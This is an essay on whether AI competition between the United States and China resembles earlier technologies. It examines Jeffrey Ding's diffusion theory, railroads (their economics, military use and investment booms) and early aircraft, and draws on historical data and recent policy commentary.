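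France was the world's centre of science until the 1830s and produced many important inventions, including the Jacquard loom. But people at the time joked that a perfect thing had to be "invented in France and worked out in England." Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and improve iron machines, and it trained them partly through mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures.

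Ding's evidence on timing and exports is good, but Britain was probably first in both invention and use, so its history can't show which of them made it rich. Cort and Watt were British, and in one count that Ding cites, Britain produced 44 percent of the major inventions between 1811 and 1849, twice the share of the next country. Ding replies that such counts are subjective and miss much of the work done elsewhere, but Britain probably still led in invention.

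### The United States and machine tools

The American case separates inventing technology from spreading it much better. By the early 20th century the United States had overtaken Britain as the world's most productive economy without being its leading inventor. American companies pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a review of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the 2024 book that grew out of the thesis.

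Most of these famous industries also developed too late to explain the change. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and only a quarter in 1909. The country had 8,000 cars in 1900. In chemicals, Germany made over 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, while the United States had seven dye-makers in 1914. But dominating a new industry was not enough to make Germany the most productive economy, since it narrowed the gap with Britain but did not overtake it.

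Ding credits machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. American manufacturers arranged specialised tools in a sequence, each performing one operation, to make parts so similar that workers could fit them into any copy of the product without filing them. Makers of guns and clocks developed the method, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars adopted it in turn.

British engineers and officials who toured American factories in the 1850s noticed that Americans used machinery in almost every branch of industry. They saw this as a threat to Britain's lead, even though British machine tools were better made. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much mechanical power per hour of work as British industry, and 2.8 times as much as German industry.

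The United States also trained far more engineers. In 1862 Congress passed the Morrill Act, which funded colleges that taught agriculture and engineering. The country had six engineering schools that year and 126 by 1917. In 1906 it had about ten times as many engineering students as Britain. Ding cites a study by the economists William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo, who found that American counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialised decades later. Engineers had a stronger effect on incomes than on patents, which suggests they mattered more for using technology than for inventing it.

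Steel is the hardest industry for Ding to explain. American output rose from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times Britain's in 1912, when a leading sector should have been growing. Ding answers that Britain pioneered many of the new methods, so the Americans had no monopoly on invention. That refutes the strict version of leading-sector theory, but it does not show that having the largest steel industry was unimportant.

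Machine tools also cannot explain all of America's rise, because the industries that used them were only part of American manufacturing, which produced less than a quarter of national income. Ding does not try to weigh other explanations such as natural resources and immigration. He makes a strong case that using technology mattered more than inventing it, but a weaker one that machine tools were the main reason for America's rise.

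### Japan's challenge in electronics

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, as the United States had overtaken Britain. Japanese companies had become leaders in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. In a 1990 *New York Times* poll, 58 percent of Americans said Japan's economic power was a greater threat to their security than the Soviet Union's military power.

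They had good reason to worry according to leading-sector theory, but Japan never overtook the United States. Japan's total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1983 to 1991 but only 0.2 percent a year for the rest of the 1990s. The gap in income per person between the two countries was larger in 2002 than in 1980.

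Ding argues that Japan made computers and electronics well but did not use them widely enough. Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in the industries that produced information technology, but fell far behind in those that relied heavily on it, especially services. The United States was also adding skilled computer workers nearly three times as fast as Japan, according to one estimate.

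The political scientist David Kang offers other explanations in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. He thinks Japan had too few people to match the American economy, and that its governments avoided the reforms it needed. Ding replies that Japan came close, reaching 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output at its peak in the early 1990s. This answers Kang's point about population but not his point about reform. Japan's stock and property markets also crashed at the start of the 1990s, which would have hurt growth no matter how well its companies used computers.

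Ding accepts that a country can fail to take the lead for many reasons, so the Japanese case only modestly supports his own theory. It is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory, because Japan had the kind of success that, according to that theory, should have made it the leading economy.

### How far to trust the theory

Ding studies only three cases, and only two of them are about one country overtaking another. He left out earlier leaders such as Venice, Portugal and the Netherlands because they rose without a technological revolution. He defends the small number by saying he wanted to trace how technology changes the balance of power, not to calculate how often it does. He also chose periods that supporters of leading-sector theory regard as their best examples. This makes the cases a fair test of that theory, but they can't show how reliably diffusion makes a country rich. The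 later book adds a statistical comparison of how computers spread in a wider group of countries.

The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. Eleven studies of general-purpose technologies named 26 between them but agreed only on steam, electricity and information technology. Yet Ding concludes that steam spread too slowly to explain Britain's rise, and electricity too slowly to explain America's. He instead credits less famous technologies, which are easier to pick out once one knows which country rose. Daniel Drezner, whose earlier work on leading sectors Ding criticises, objects that the theory is of little use for the future unless people can identify general-purpose technologies in advance.

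Ding answers that researchers can do this to some extent by checking how many fields mention a technology in their patents. AI does well on such measures. But he also says the newest technology is often not the one that matters most at the time, and he suggests that better batteries or wider use of electricity could still have large effects.

The theory would also be circular if the only evidence of diffusion were economic growth. Ding mostly avoids this by counting things such as electric motors, horsepower and engineering students. His evidence on Japan is less independent, because productivity growth in the industries that use computers is close to the result he wants to explain. Growth can also cause diffusion, since a growing economy can afford more machines. Counts can mislead too, because a government that sets targets for adopting AI may get many installations that people rarely use.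 Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks who decides what qualifies as successful use, and points out that systems which look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, raise the most serious doubt, which is that AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. An AI system that writes software can do some of the work of fitting AI to a company's needs, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory it powered. As such systems improve, a country will depend less on its supply of engineers.

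In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding suggested that AI might take four decades from the advances of the 2010s to affect national productivity, which would put the main gains around the 2050s. On that timescale, an American lead of seven months in models would hardly matter. If AI did most of the engineering, the gains could come much sooner, although companies would still have to reorganise their work, buy equipment and get enough computing power.

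Much would then depend on who could get the best systems. If anyone could rent or download an AI engineer, countries that had invented nothing could catch up quickly, and invention would matter even less than Ding thinks. If one government kept the best systems for its own companies, those companies could use them first in every industry. The inventing country would gain a lasting advantage from faster diffusion at home, rather than from the export profits that leading-sector theory emphasises.

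Ding's argument is also about productivity, not military strength. In his 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, he said that it had less bearing on military power and control of supply chains. The argument therefore does not refute the fear that China could use a better model to attack American networks, though it does suggest that the first army to have an advanced weapon may still lose its advantage to one that equips more of its units.

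### China's diffusion record

In the same testimony Ding estimated how good China is at spreading technology. He took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of measures, and separated those about creating new technology from those about spreading it. The first group included spending on research by top companies, and the second included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings:

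| | Average rank for innovation | Average rank for diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China was almost level with the United States at inventing things but far behind at spreading them. Ding called this a "diffusion deficit" and compared it with a similar deficit in the Soviet Union that led foreigners to overestimate Soviet technology after the Second World War. He found that only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had recently published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. He concluded that China was less likely to keep rising than its patents and research spending suggested.

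These figures measure the conditions for spreading technology more than the spread itself, and they predate ChatGPT. Some of Ding's other evidence is even older. China ranked only 20th for robots per factory worker in 2018, but it now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

Chinese people have also taken up AI quickly. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports that 515 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier. Qian's *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems* describes a survey in which 88 percent of Chinese respondents used AI intentionally, compared with 48 percent of Americans. Ding had already noted that consumer products such as mobile payments spread quickly in China and that its businesses were the slow adopters, so these figures contradict him less than they may seem to.

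The evidence on how Chinese businesses are using AI is mixed. Joe Ngai, who heads the consulting firm McKinsey in Greater China, says in Caixin's *McKinsey’s China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven’t Reaped the Benefits* (2026) that Chinese companies are the most active in adopting AI but struggle to turn it into business results. He says this problem is common worldwide, with about 90 percent of companies experimenting with AI and only about 40 percent getting a financial return. Technology executives quoted by Wong (2026), in *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones*, say small Chinese companies are adopting AI faster than large ones. If they are right, one of Ding's main worries about China, that technology does not reach its smaller companies, may be out of date.

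The Chinese government's AI Plus plan aims to spread AI through the whole economy, but the government has begun to worry about jobs. According to *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), the State Council told local governments in October 2026 to be careful about how fast they introduce AI in industries that employ many people. This caution could slow the spread of AI even where companies have the skills to adopt it.

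In an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still described a "diffusion marathon" that would last decades. His distinction between using AI and gaining from it remains useful, and Ngai's account supports it. But his rankings from 2020 are no longer good evidence that China is slow to adopt AI. Nobody has yet shown that either country is turning AI into productivity much faster than the other.

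### A test for historical comparisons

Ding's work shows how much a comparison can depend on details that a slogan such as "AI is the new electricity" leaves out. Three questions help to test one:

1. What is alike in the two cases?
2. What is different?
3. Does the conclusion depend on the difference?

Ding's comparison holds only in part. Like machine tools, AI has uses in most industries, and companies must change how they work before they benefit much from it. But AI can also do some of the engineering and research itself, which machine tools could not. This difference matters a lot for his forty-year delay and his emphasis on engineers, because both come from periods when only people could adapt a machine to a new use. It matters much less for his finding about export profits. Cotton made up well over a third of Britain's major exports in 1801 but contributed little to its economic growth,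 and a country that sells AI to the world could likewise gain less from the sales than from using AI at home.

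## The comparison with railroads

Railroads, like AI, needed a lot of money and construction before most people got much use from them. Some people who compare the two expect AI infrastructure to make a country powerful, as railroads seem to have done for the United States. Others expect a crash like the ones that ruined railroad investors in 1873 and 1893. Governments also once built railways in other countries to gain influence over them, and the United States and China now hope to gain similar influence by exporting AI systems.

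### Who compares AI with railroads

American officials compare AI with railroads less than one might expect. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, prefers 20th-century comparisons. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), he recalled the atomic age, the space race and the invention of the internet. Four months later, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he called the AI race very like the space race, except that it "has no finish line". At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz drew his lesson from the light regulation of the early internet, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared AI mainly with electricity.

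The railroad comparison comes more often from AI companies and economists. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) says that the United States "went big on railroads, electricity, and broadband" and gained a huge long-term advantage from all three, and it concludes that "infrastructure is destiny". OpenAI used this history to ask for faster permits, federal loan guarantees for buying chips, and priority access to scarce electrical equipment, so it stood to benefit if policymakers accepted the comparison.

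Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who used to teach the history of booms and busts, said in October 2025 that the country could be in a period "like the late 1800s when the railroads came in" (transcript in The Singju Post, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on America’s Investment Boom and Economic Outlook*, 2025). He considered the 1990s an even closer match. Both periods brought fast growth and ended in a crash.

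### Whether railroads made the United States powerful

Britain opened the first public railway to use steam locomotives in 1825 and the first to link two large cities, Liverpool and Manchester, in 1830. By 1840 the United States had more track than Britain.

| Year | Miles of railway, United States | Miles of railway, Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2,800 | 1,500 |
| 1860 | 31,000 | 9,100 |
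| 1890 | 165,000 | 17,300 |

These totals favor the larger country. In 1890 Britain had more than three times as much track per square mile as the United States, which had about five times as much per person. By either measure, Britain's head start had not stopped other countries from building railways.

American companies first imported British locomotives and rails. British engines ran badly on cheap American lines with sharp curves, so American builders added swivelling wheels at the front. By 1840 an English company was buying engines from Philadelphia to pull trains up a steep hill near Birmingham. Britain sold locomotives abroad from the start, although it restricted the export of many textile machines until 1843. The United States, by contrast, restricts exports of its best AI chips.

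OpenAI describes railroads as something private companies built because people wanted them, and contrasts this with construction ordered by the Chinese government. This account leaves out a lot of government help. Between 1850 and 1871, Congress gave railroad companies about 131 million acres of public land, an area nearly as large as France. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, describes the terms in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, companies received alternating one-mile squares of land along their routes, and the land rose in value once the trains arrived. They also got low-interest, 30-year federal loans, then borrowed from private investors against the same assets.

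Most American lines received no federal land, so OpenAI is partly right about private enterprise. In the West, however, companies often built well ahead of demand. The historian Richard White argued in *Railroaded* (2011) that the country would have done better to build many of those lines later.

Economists have argued for 60 years about how much the railroads added to American growth. In 1964 Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel Prize, asked what it would have cost to move the same goods in 1890 by canal, river and wagon. He called the extra cost the "social saving" of the railroads:

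social saving = (cost without railroads − cost by rail) × goods carried in 1890

Robert Fogel estimated that shipping farm products by rail instead of by water and wagon saved the United States at most 2.7 percent of national output in 1890. The saving would have been smaller if Americans had dug some 5,000 more miles of canals. Including other freight would have raised it to roughly 5 percent. Fogel concluded that no single invention had been essential to American growth.

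One weakness of this method is that it leaves farms and towns where they were in 1890, although many would not have existed without a railroad. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried to correct for this in 2016. They worked out the cheapest route between every pair of counties and used it to calculate each county's "market access":

MAₒ = Σ_d N_d × τₒ_d^(−θ)

Here N_d is the population of another county d, τₒ_d is the cost of sending goods there from county o, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as the cost rises. A county therefore has high market access if it can ship goods cheaply to many people. As the network grew between 1870 and 1890, a 1 percent rise in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about half a percent. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated that without railroads, American farmland would have been worth 60 percent less in 1890. Fogel's extra canals would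 have made up only about an eighth of the loss.

A 60 percent fall in the value of farmland works out to a yearly loss of 3.2 percent of national output, a little more than Fogel's 2.7 percent. The second percentage is much smaller than the first because farmland was only one part of the economy.

In a 2024 study of manufacturing, Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg reached a much larger figure, estimating that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railroads. Many manufacturers were producing less than they should have, perhaps because they could not borrow enough, so each extra worker or machine added more value than it cost. Railroads gave these manufacturers more customers and a reason to expand. Fogel's method misses this gain because it assumes that the economy was already using its workers and money well. The larger estimate depends heavily on how badly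 the economy was using them, which is hard to measure even today.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated that railroad companies captured less than a tenth of the benefit they created. This fits Ding's view that a country can gain more from using a technology than from selling it. The Council of Economic Advisers, a group of White House economists, has collected forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP, ranging from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Economists still disagree about railroads after 130 years, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these forecasts.

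India is a good test of OpenAI's idea that infrastructure is destiny. By 1900 it had more miles of railway than Britain. Donaldson found in a separate study that the arrival of a railway raised farm income in an Indian district by about 16 percent. But India remained a poor colony. British investors owned much of the network, and for decades Indian taxpayers guaranteed their profits. In the United States, the effect of railroads on national power also depended on the country having its own government, industries and banks to make use of them.

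The Critic's *Beijing sees AI as the foundation of a new industrial age* makes a similar point about steam engines in general. In the 1760s the Russian engineer Ivan Polzunov built a working steam engine at a time when Russia produced more metal than Britain, but Russian ironworks had little reason to adopt it because water power was cheap. The Critic argues that China is now like industrial Britain, because it builds AI into factories and power grids, and that the United States is like Polzunov's Russia. The comparison between the United States and Russia is unconvincing, because Russia did almost nothing with its engine, while American companies are spending more on AI data centres than anyone else.

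### How Prussia used its railways

Railways affected military power sooner and more visibly than they affected national income. When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866 over the leadership of Germany, Prussia had five railway lines to the front and Austria had one. Prussian trains carried 197,000 soldiers and 55,000 horses to the frontier in 21 days. Prussia won the decisive battle, at Königgrätz, less than three weeks after the fighting began.

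The railways were much less useful once the army had crossed the border. Officers sent supplies forward faster than anyone could unload them, and nearly 18,000 tons got stuck on the lines while the soldiers took food from the countryside. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the Prussian general staff, then put army officers and railway officials jointly in charge of the main lines, and his staff wrote detailed timetables for the next war.

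That war came in 1870, against France. The French railways were at least as good as the German ones, with more double track and rolling stock. But Prussia and its German allies moved about 460,000 soldiers to the border in 18 days. At the end of July, France had only about 200,000 there, roughly half the number its planners had expected. The French army had sent regiments to the front before their reservists joined them. Some reservists from northern France had to report to a depot in Algeria and then travel back to fight in Alsace. One French general telegraphed from Belfort that he could not find his brigade and did not know what to do.

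The Germans also had more men and better artillery, so their timetables were only part of the reason they won. But France had good railways and gained little from them because it had no plan for using them. The American armed forces can take more than a year to approve an AI model, so they too could gain little from having good technology, though this is less of a risk in hacking.

Prussia's advantage disappeared as its rivals copied its methods. After 1871 France improved its lines and planning, and in September 1914 it used them to move troops from its eastern border to the Paris region, which helped it stop the German advance at the Marne. By then German generals had also watched Russia plan new lines, financed by French loans, towards the German border. Some of them expected Russia's railway progress to help make it too strong by about 1917, and argued for fighting sooner. Some analysts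 fear that China might attack Taiwan for a similar reason, if it expected the United States to gain a lasting lead in AI.

### The size of the building boom

Investment is the easiest part of the comparison to measure. The most widely quoted estimates come from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, whose *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) describes the current phase of AI as an infrastructure project as much as a software one. He projects that Americans will invest $10.3 trillion in data centres and related equipment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history*. Railroad investment averaged 2.2 percent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

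Shares of GDP are much better than sums of money for comparing the AI boom with the railroads. Henderson, in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, puts the cost of the railroads at about $173 billion in today's dollars. By that measure the AI boom would be 60 times as large, but mostly because the American economy has grown so much. Kratsios also compared sums of money in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), where he said that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, three times the cost of reaching the Moon.

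*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) adds two more recent booms. Its figures for AI cover only capital spending by the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres.

| Boom | Share of US GDP | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.2% a year | 1870–90 | The Irish Times |
| Highways | 1.1% a year | 1956–73 | The Irish Times |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1.2% | 2000 (peak) | Slok |
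| Housing | 6.6% | 2005 (peak) | Slok |
| AI, hyperscalers only | 1.4% | 2025 | Slok |
| AI, Goldman Sachs estimate | 1.9% | 2026 | Mint |
| AI, Van Nieuwerburgh's projection | 3.6% a year | 2025–32 | Mint |

So far, the AI boom is smaller than the railroad boom was. It would become the largest ever in a single new industry only if companies spent as much as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, and even then it would be larger per year but not in total. Eight years of AI investment at 3.6 percent of GDP would add up to about 29 percent of one year's GDP, while 20 years of railroad investment at 2.2 percent add up to 44 percent.

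The White House economists' own comparison is weaker because its two figures measure different things. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and likens this to the railroad boom. In a footnote, the staff acknowledge that they could not find the same statistic for railroads. They instead give railroad investment as a share of GDP, which rose from 0.2 percent in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 percent in 1854. Investment can be a large share of GDP every year without adding to growth if the amount invested stays the same.

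### Who lost money and what was left

American railroads roughly doubled their mileage between 1865 and 1873, largely with borrowed money. On September 18, 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific, a line through nearly empty country. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and about a quarter of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt in the next few years. A second wave of bankruptcies began in 1893, and by mid-1894 companies with about a quarter of the nation's track were bankrupt, including the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe.

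The losses fell on shareholders and bondholders, many of them in Britain and Germany, and on workers who lost their jobs or part of their wages. But trains usually kept running, because courts appointed managers to operate the bankrupt lines while bankers such as J. P. Morgan reduced their debts. The network, a good deal of which Europeans had paid for, grew from about 70,000 miles in 1873 to 93,000 in 1880.

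Debt caused much of the damage. A railroad owed interest on its bonds even when traffic fell, whereas a company that pays for construction out of its profits can stop building. Until recently the big technology companies mostly paid for data centres out of profits. According to The Irish Times, five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent 38 percent of their operating cash flow on capital investment in 2020 and 69 percent in 2025. In 2026 they expect to spend 113 percent, or $801 billion, so they have to borrow. Oracle's spending is 138 percent above its cash flow. Much of the lending comes from banks and private funds that publish little about it.

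*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the risks to the wider economy as moderate but says the boom can last only if AI companies meet very high earnings expectations. Most of the five companies also have large, profitable businesses outside AI, whereas the Northern Pacific had no such business outside its railroad.

A crash in AI would leave less behind than the railroad crashes did. Early iron rails could wear out within a few years on busy lines, but the land, embankments, tunnels and bridges lasted for generations. Technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and new chips can make old ones uneconomic sooner. An owner of $100 billion of tunnels that last a century has to replace about $1 billion of them a year, compared with $20 billion a year for the same value of chips that last five years. Data-centre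 buildings and power connections last much longer, but they are of little use for AI without chips.

The slump after 1873 lasted more than five years, and the United States came out of it with most of its railroads in working order. After an AI slump of that length, most of today's chips would be obsolete. American developers could lose part of their lead over China in compute if investors refused to pay for replacements while the Chinese government kept spending. But a crash would also make existing chips cheap for a few years, and surviving companies might put them to better use than the original buyers did. Something similar happened with the fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s, most of which was still idle when those companies failed.

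In Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, Wheeler worries less about a crash than about the power of the winners. Railroads with no local competitor charged as much as customers could bear. Wheeler writes that a short trip from a small town to Chicago could cost twice as much per unit of weight as a longer trip on a route with competition. In 1887 Congress created its first regulatory agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to stop such discrimination. Wheeler wants similar rules for AI companies that receive public money. He treats computing capacity as something many people can share without using it up, but a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. This makes compute more like railroad track than he allows, which helps his case. His argument applies less well to AI models, because customers can choose among many.

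### Railways in other people's countries

In 1896 China allowed Russia to build the Chinese Eastern Railway across Manchuria as a short cut to the Russian port of Vladivostok. Russia used its own wide, five-foot gauge, founded the city of Harbin and brought in guards to protect the line. The railway gave Russia real control over the region but alarmed Japan, especially after Russia added a branch to a naval base at Port Arthur. Japan attacked in 1904, won, and took over most of the branch. In 1931 Japanese officers blew up a piece of this track, blamed Chinese troops and used the explosion as a pretext to conquer Manchuria. In 1935 the Soviet Union sold the rest of the railway to Japan's puppet government there.

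Germany's attempt was less disastrous but not much more successful. In 1903 a group led by Deutsche Bank won the right to extend a railway through the Ottoman Empire to Baghdad, and the Ottoman government guaranteed the group a minimum income per kilometre. British officials feared a German route to the Persian Gulf and tried for years to block or share the project. Britain and Germany had settled most of their differences over the railway by June 1914. When war broke out that summer, the line was still unfinished in the mountains of southern Turkey and across a long stretch of Mesopotamia. The Ottomans joined Germany's side, though largely because they feared Russia. Trains could not run the whole way to Baghdad until 1940, long after Germany had lost its stake.

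A shared railway gauge can also tie countries together, since ordinary trains cannot pass from one gauge to another. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania still run mostly on the Russian gauge more than 30 years after they left the Soviet Union. But spreading a standard does not always give its inventor control. More than half of the world's track uses the English engineer George Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and a country that adopted it could buy its locomotives from Germany or the United States. Railways can also switch gauges when someone is willing to pay. Over two days in 1886, railroad workers in the American South moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track to match the rest of the country.

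A standard brings power mainly when one supplier owns something that users cannot replace. Nvidia is partly in that position because many developers write software that runs only on its chips. AI model makers are not, since customers can often switch models with small changes to their programs.

### From 5G to AI exports

American politicians more often cite a recent case, the equipment for 5G mobile networks. In *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate, Smith says that American and European companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia once set the standards for telecom equipment. Then Huawei invested in better products, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, and Huawei became the main supplier in many developing countries. Smith expects the same contest over AI and thinks the first mover will probably win. He told the senators that the "number one factor" would be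 whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of "another Huawei".

Microsoft has an obvious interest in this view because it sells AI services in many countries. But the 5G case shows that a country can lose control of a technology it uses widely. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the United States built 5G networks on a large scale but still depended on hardware made elsewhere. He blames weak manufacturing, too little influence over standards and a lack of timely investment.

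What the United States lost is less clear. Americans got their 5G networks, with equipment mostly from Sweden, Finland and South Korea, all friendly countries. The main costs came from distrust of Huawei, since a network's supplier matters most to countries that have reason to fear it. Britain ordered its phone companies in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and Congress has provided about $5 billion to help small American carriers remove Chinese equipment.

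The 5G experience helped shape the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. It offers foreign governments whole packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security systems and applications. At the APEC meeting in Korea, Kratsios promised support through federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. OpenAI has its own programme for governments that want AI systems on "democratic rails" (OpenAI, 2025).

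China has similar programmes. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* reports that Huawei sells governments packages of data centres, chips, software, training and maintenance, and is building up this business in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East. A weaker chip can still attract a buyer if it comes in a cheap package from a company that already runs the national phone network. Chinese open-weight models add to the appeal. CSIS's own historical parallel is the Suez Canal. Britain opposed its construction, but so much British trade came to depend on the canal that in 1875 Britain bought the Egyptian government's 44 percent share, gaining influence over a canal it had not built.

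The United States has an advantage in AI exports that it lacked in 5G. Huawei could make as much telecom equipment as its customers wanted, but it cannot make enough AI chips even for China. It may be able to supply a few showcase data centres abroad, but for now it can hardly repeat its success in phone networks. The United States faces a greater risk from open-weight models, which China can supply without limit. According to Edelman, they can cost companies about 5 percent as much as American models.

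AI also keeps customers dependent on their supplier for longer than railways did. Chips have a shorter life than tunnels, which makes them a worse investment but gives their supplier more lasting influence. When Argentina bought out its British-owned railways in 1948, it could keep running the trains. A government that seized an American-built data centre would soon need new chips, and the United States could refuse to license their export.

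Edelman describes great anxiety in Europe about depending on American AI companies that Washington could order to cut off their customers. The Trump administration tries to answer this worry by promising independence. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, and urges countries not to aim for full self-sufficiency. But OpenAI recommends exporting AI infrastructure partly because it will "bind partners into long-term alliances", which gives foreign buyers good reason to keep a second supplier.

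### Why no country won the railroads

Britain invented the steam railway and earned money by building and financing lines on several continents, but it could not stop other countries from having their own. The United States built the largest network and became the largest economy, and its railroads clearly contributed to that, though economists dispute how much. Germany and France also grew richer with railways. For a few years, Prussia made the best military use of them. None of these successes kept other countries from benefiting from railways, and nobody at the time could have identified a point when the contest was over.

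This history supports OpenAI's case for building, as long as people can use what companies build. It also supports Smith's view that a country should care how widely others adopt its technology, although Russia's experience in Manchuria is a warning that influence can bring losses. It does not support the idea that the AI race must have one winner and one loser.

People who expect a single winner can reply that AI may speed up AI research, whereas railroads could not design better railroads. The United States can also restrict the supply of advanced chips much more tightly than anyone could have restricted the supply of iron rails. These differences make railroads a poor guide to whether a lead in AI could become decisive. They matter much less for the economic lessons, because a country would still need customers, skilled workers and sound finances to gain much from its data centres.

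## The comparison with aircraft

Armed forces were among the first and largest buyers of aircraft, and in air combat a better machine can make an older one almost useless. Aircraft are therefore a harder case than railroads for anyone who doubts that a country can win at a technology. Leads in aviation have lasted from a few months to decades, largely because some machines were much easier to copy than others.

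### Who compares AI with aircraft

American officials often mention aircraft but rarely base arguments on them. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*, Kratsios (2025) listed the Wright brothers with Edison's light bulb and the Moon landing as products of a spirit he hoped to revive. An opinion article in Fortune uses airline safety as a model for learning from AI failures. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI's effect on armed forces with that of electricity rather than that of any single weapon.

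*AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes the fullest comparison, modelling national power in AI on air power. In this model, a country needs skilled workers, current knowledge and laboratories to keep producing better combat aircraft. The wider the gap between two generations of aircraft, the less chance the older one has. Analysts would measure AI in a similar way, with AI agents as the first generation. Aircraft also depend on airfields and carriers, and AI on data centres, all of which an enemy can find and attack. The paper cites an Iranian warning that American companies in the Gulf were possible military targets.

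The strongest evidence for this argument comes from air combat. Over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982, Israeli pilots shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft and lost none in air combat. The Israelis flew new American F-15s and F-16s, mostly against older Soviet MiGs, and had better radar, jamming and training. If AI agents come to direct drones or to attack and defend computer networks, the side with the weaker agents could lose just as badly. But Israel's victory in the air did not settle the war on the ground, and its army stayed in Lebanon until 2000.

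Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* draws a different lesson from the stealth bomber, which is hard to detect by radar. When the United States built one, its rivals had slightly worse aircraft, whereas a country without nuclear weapons had nothing comparable to them. The essay argues that unless AI rapidly improves itself, a country two years behind will also have slightly worse AI and can catch up.

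"Slightly worse" understates the gap in stealth aircraft. The first American stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and China had nothing similar until its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017. F-117s attacked Baghdad repeatedly in the Gulf War of 1991, and Iraq did not shoot one down. The example still supports the essay's main point, because the United States had superior stealth for 34 years and was never able to dominate China, which had nuclear weapons throughout.

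The First World War offers a closer precedent for a lead of several months, like the present American lead in AI models. In the summer of 1915, Germany introduced fighters with a machine gun that fired between the blades of the spinning propeller. Allied crews suffered until new British and French fighters arrived early in 1916. Germany regained the advantage that autumn, and in April 1917 the British lost 245 aircraft while the Germans lost 66. By the summer, the British had regained the advantage with better fighters. Many airmen died because of these leads, but none of the leads decided the war.

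### How the Wright brothers' country fell behind

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew for 12 seconds at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on December 17, 1903. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles without landing, which no European aircraft matched for more than three years. They then stopped flying for two and a half years, because anyone who saw the machine might copy it before they had sold it. In February 1908 the US Army accepted their bid to build one for $25,000, and French buyers agreed to pay for manufacturing rights, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers*.

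Secrecy protected the Wright brothers only until they had customers. Wilbur began flying in public near Le Mans, France, in August 1908. Louis Blériot was in the crowd, and less than a year later he flew across the English Channel in an aircraft of his own.

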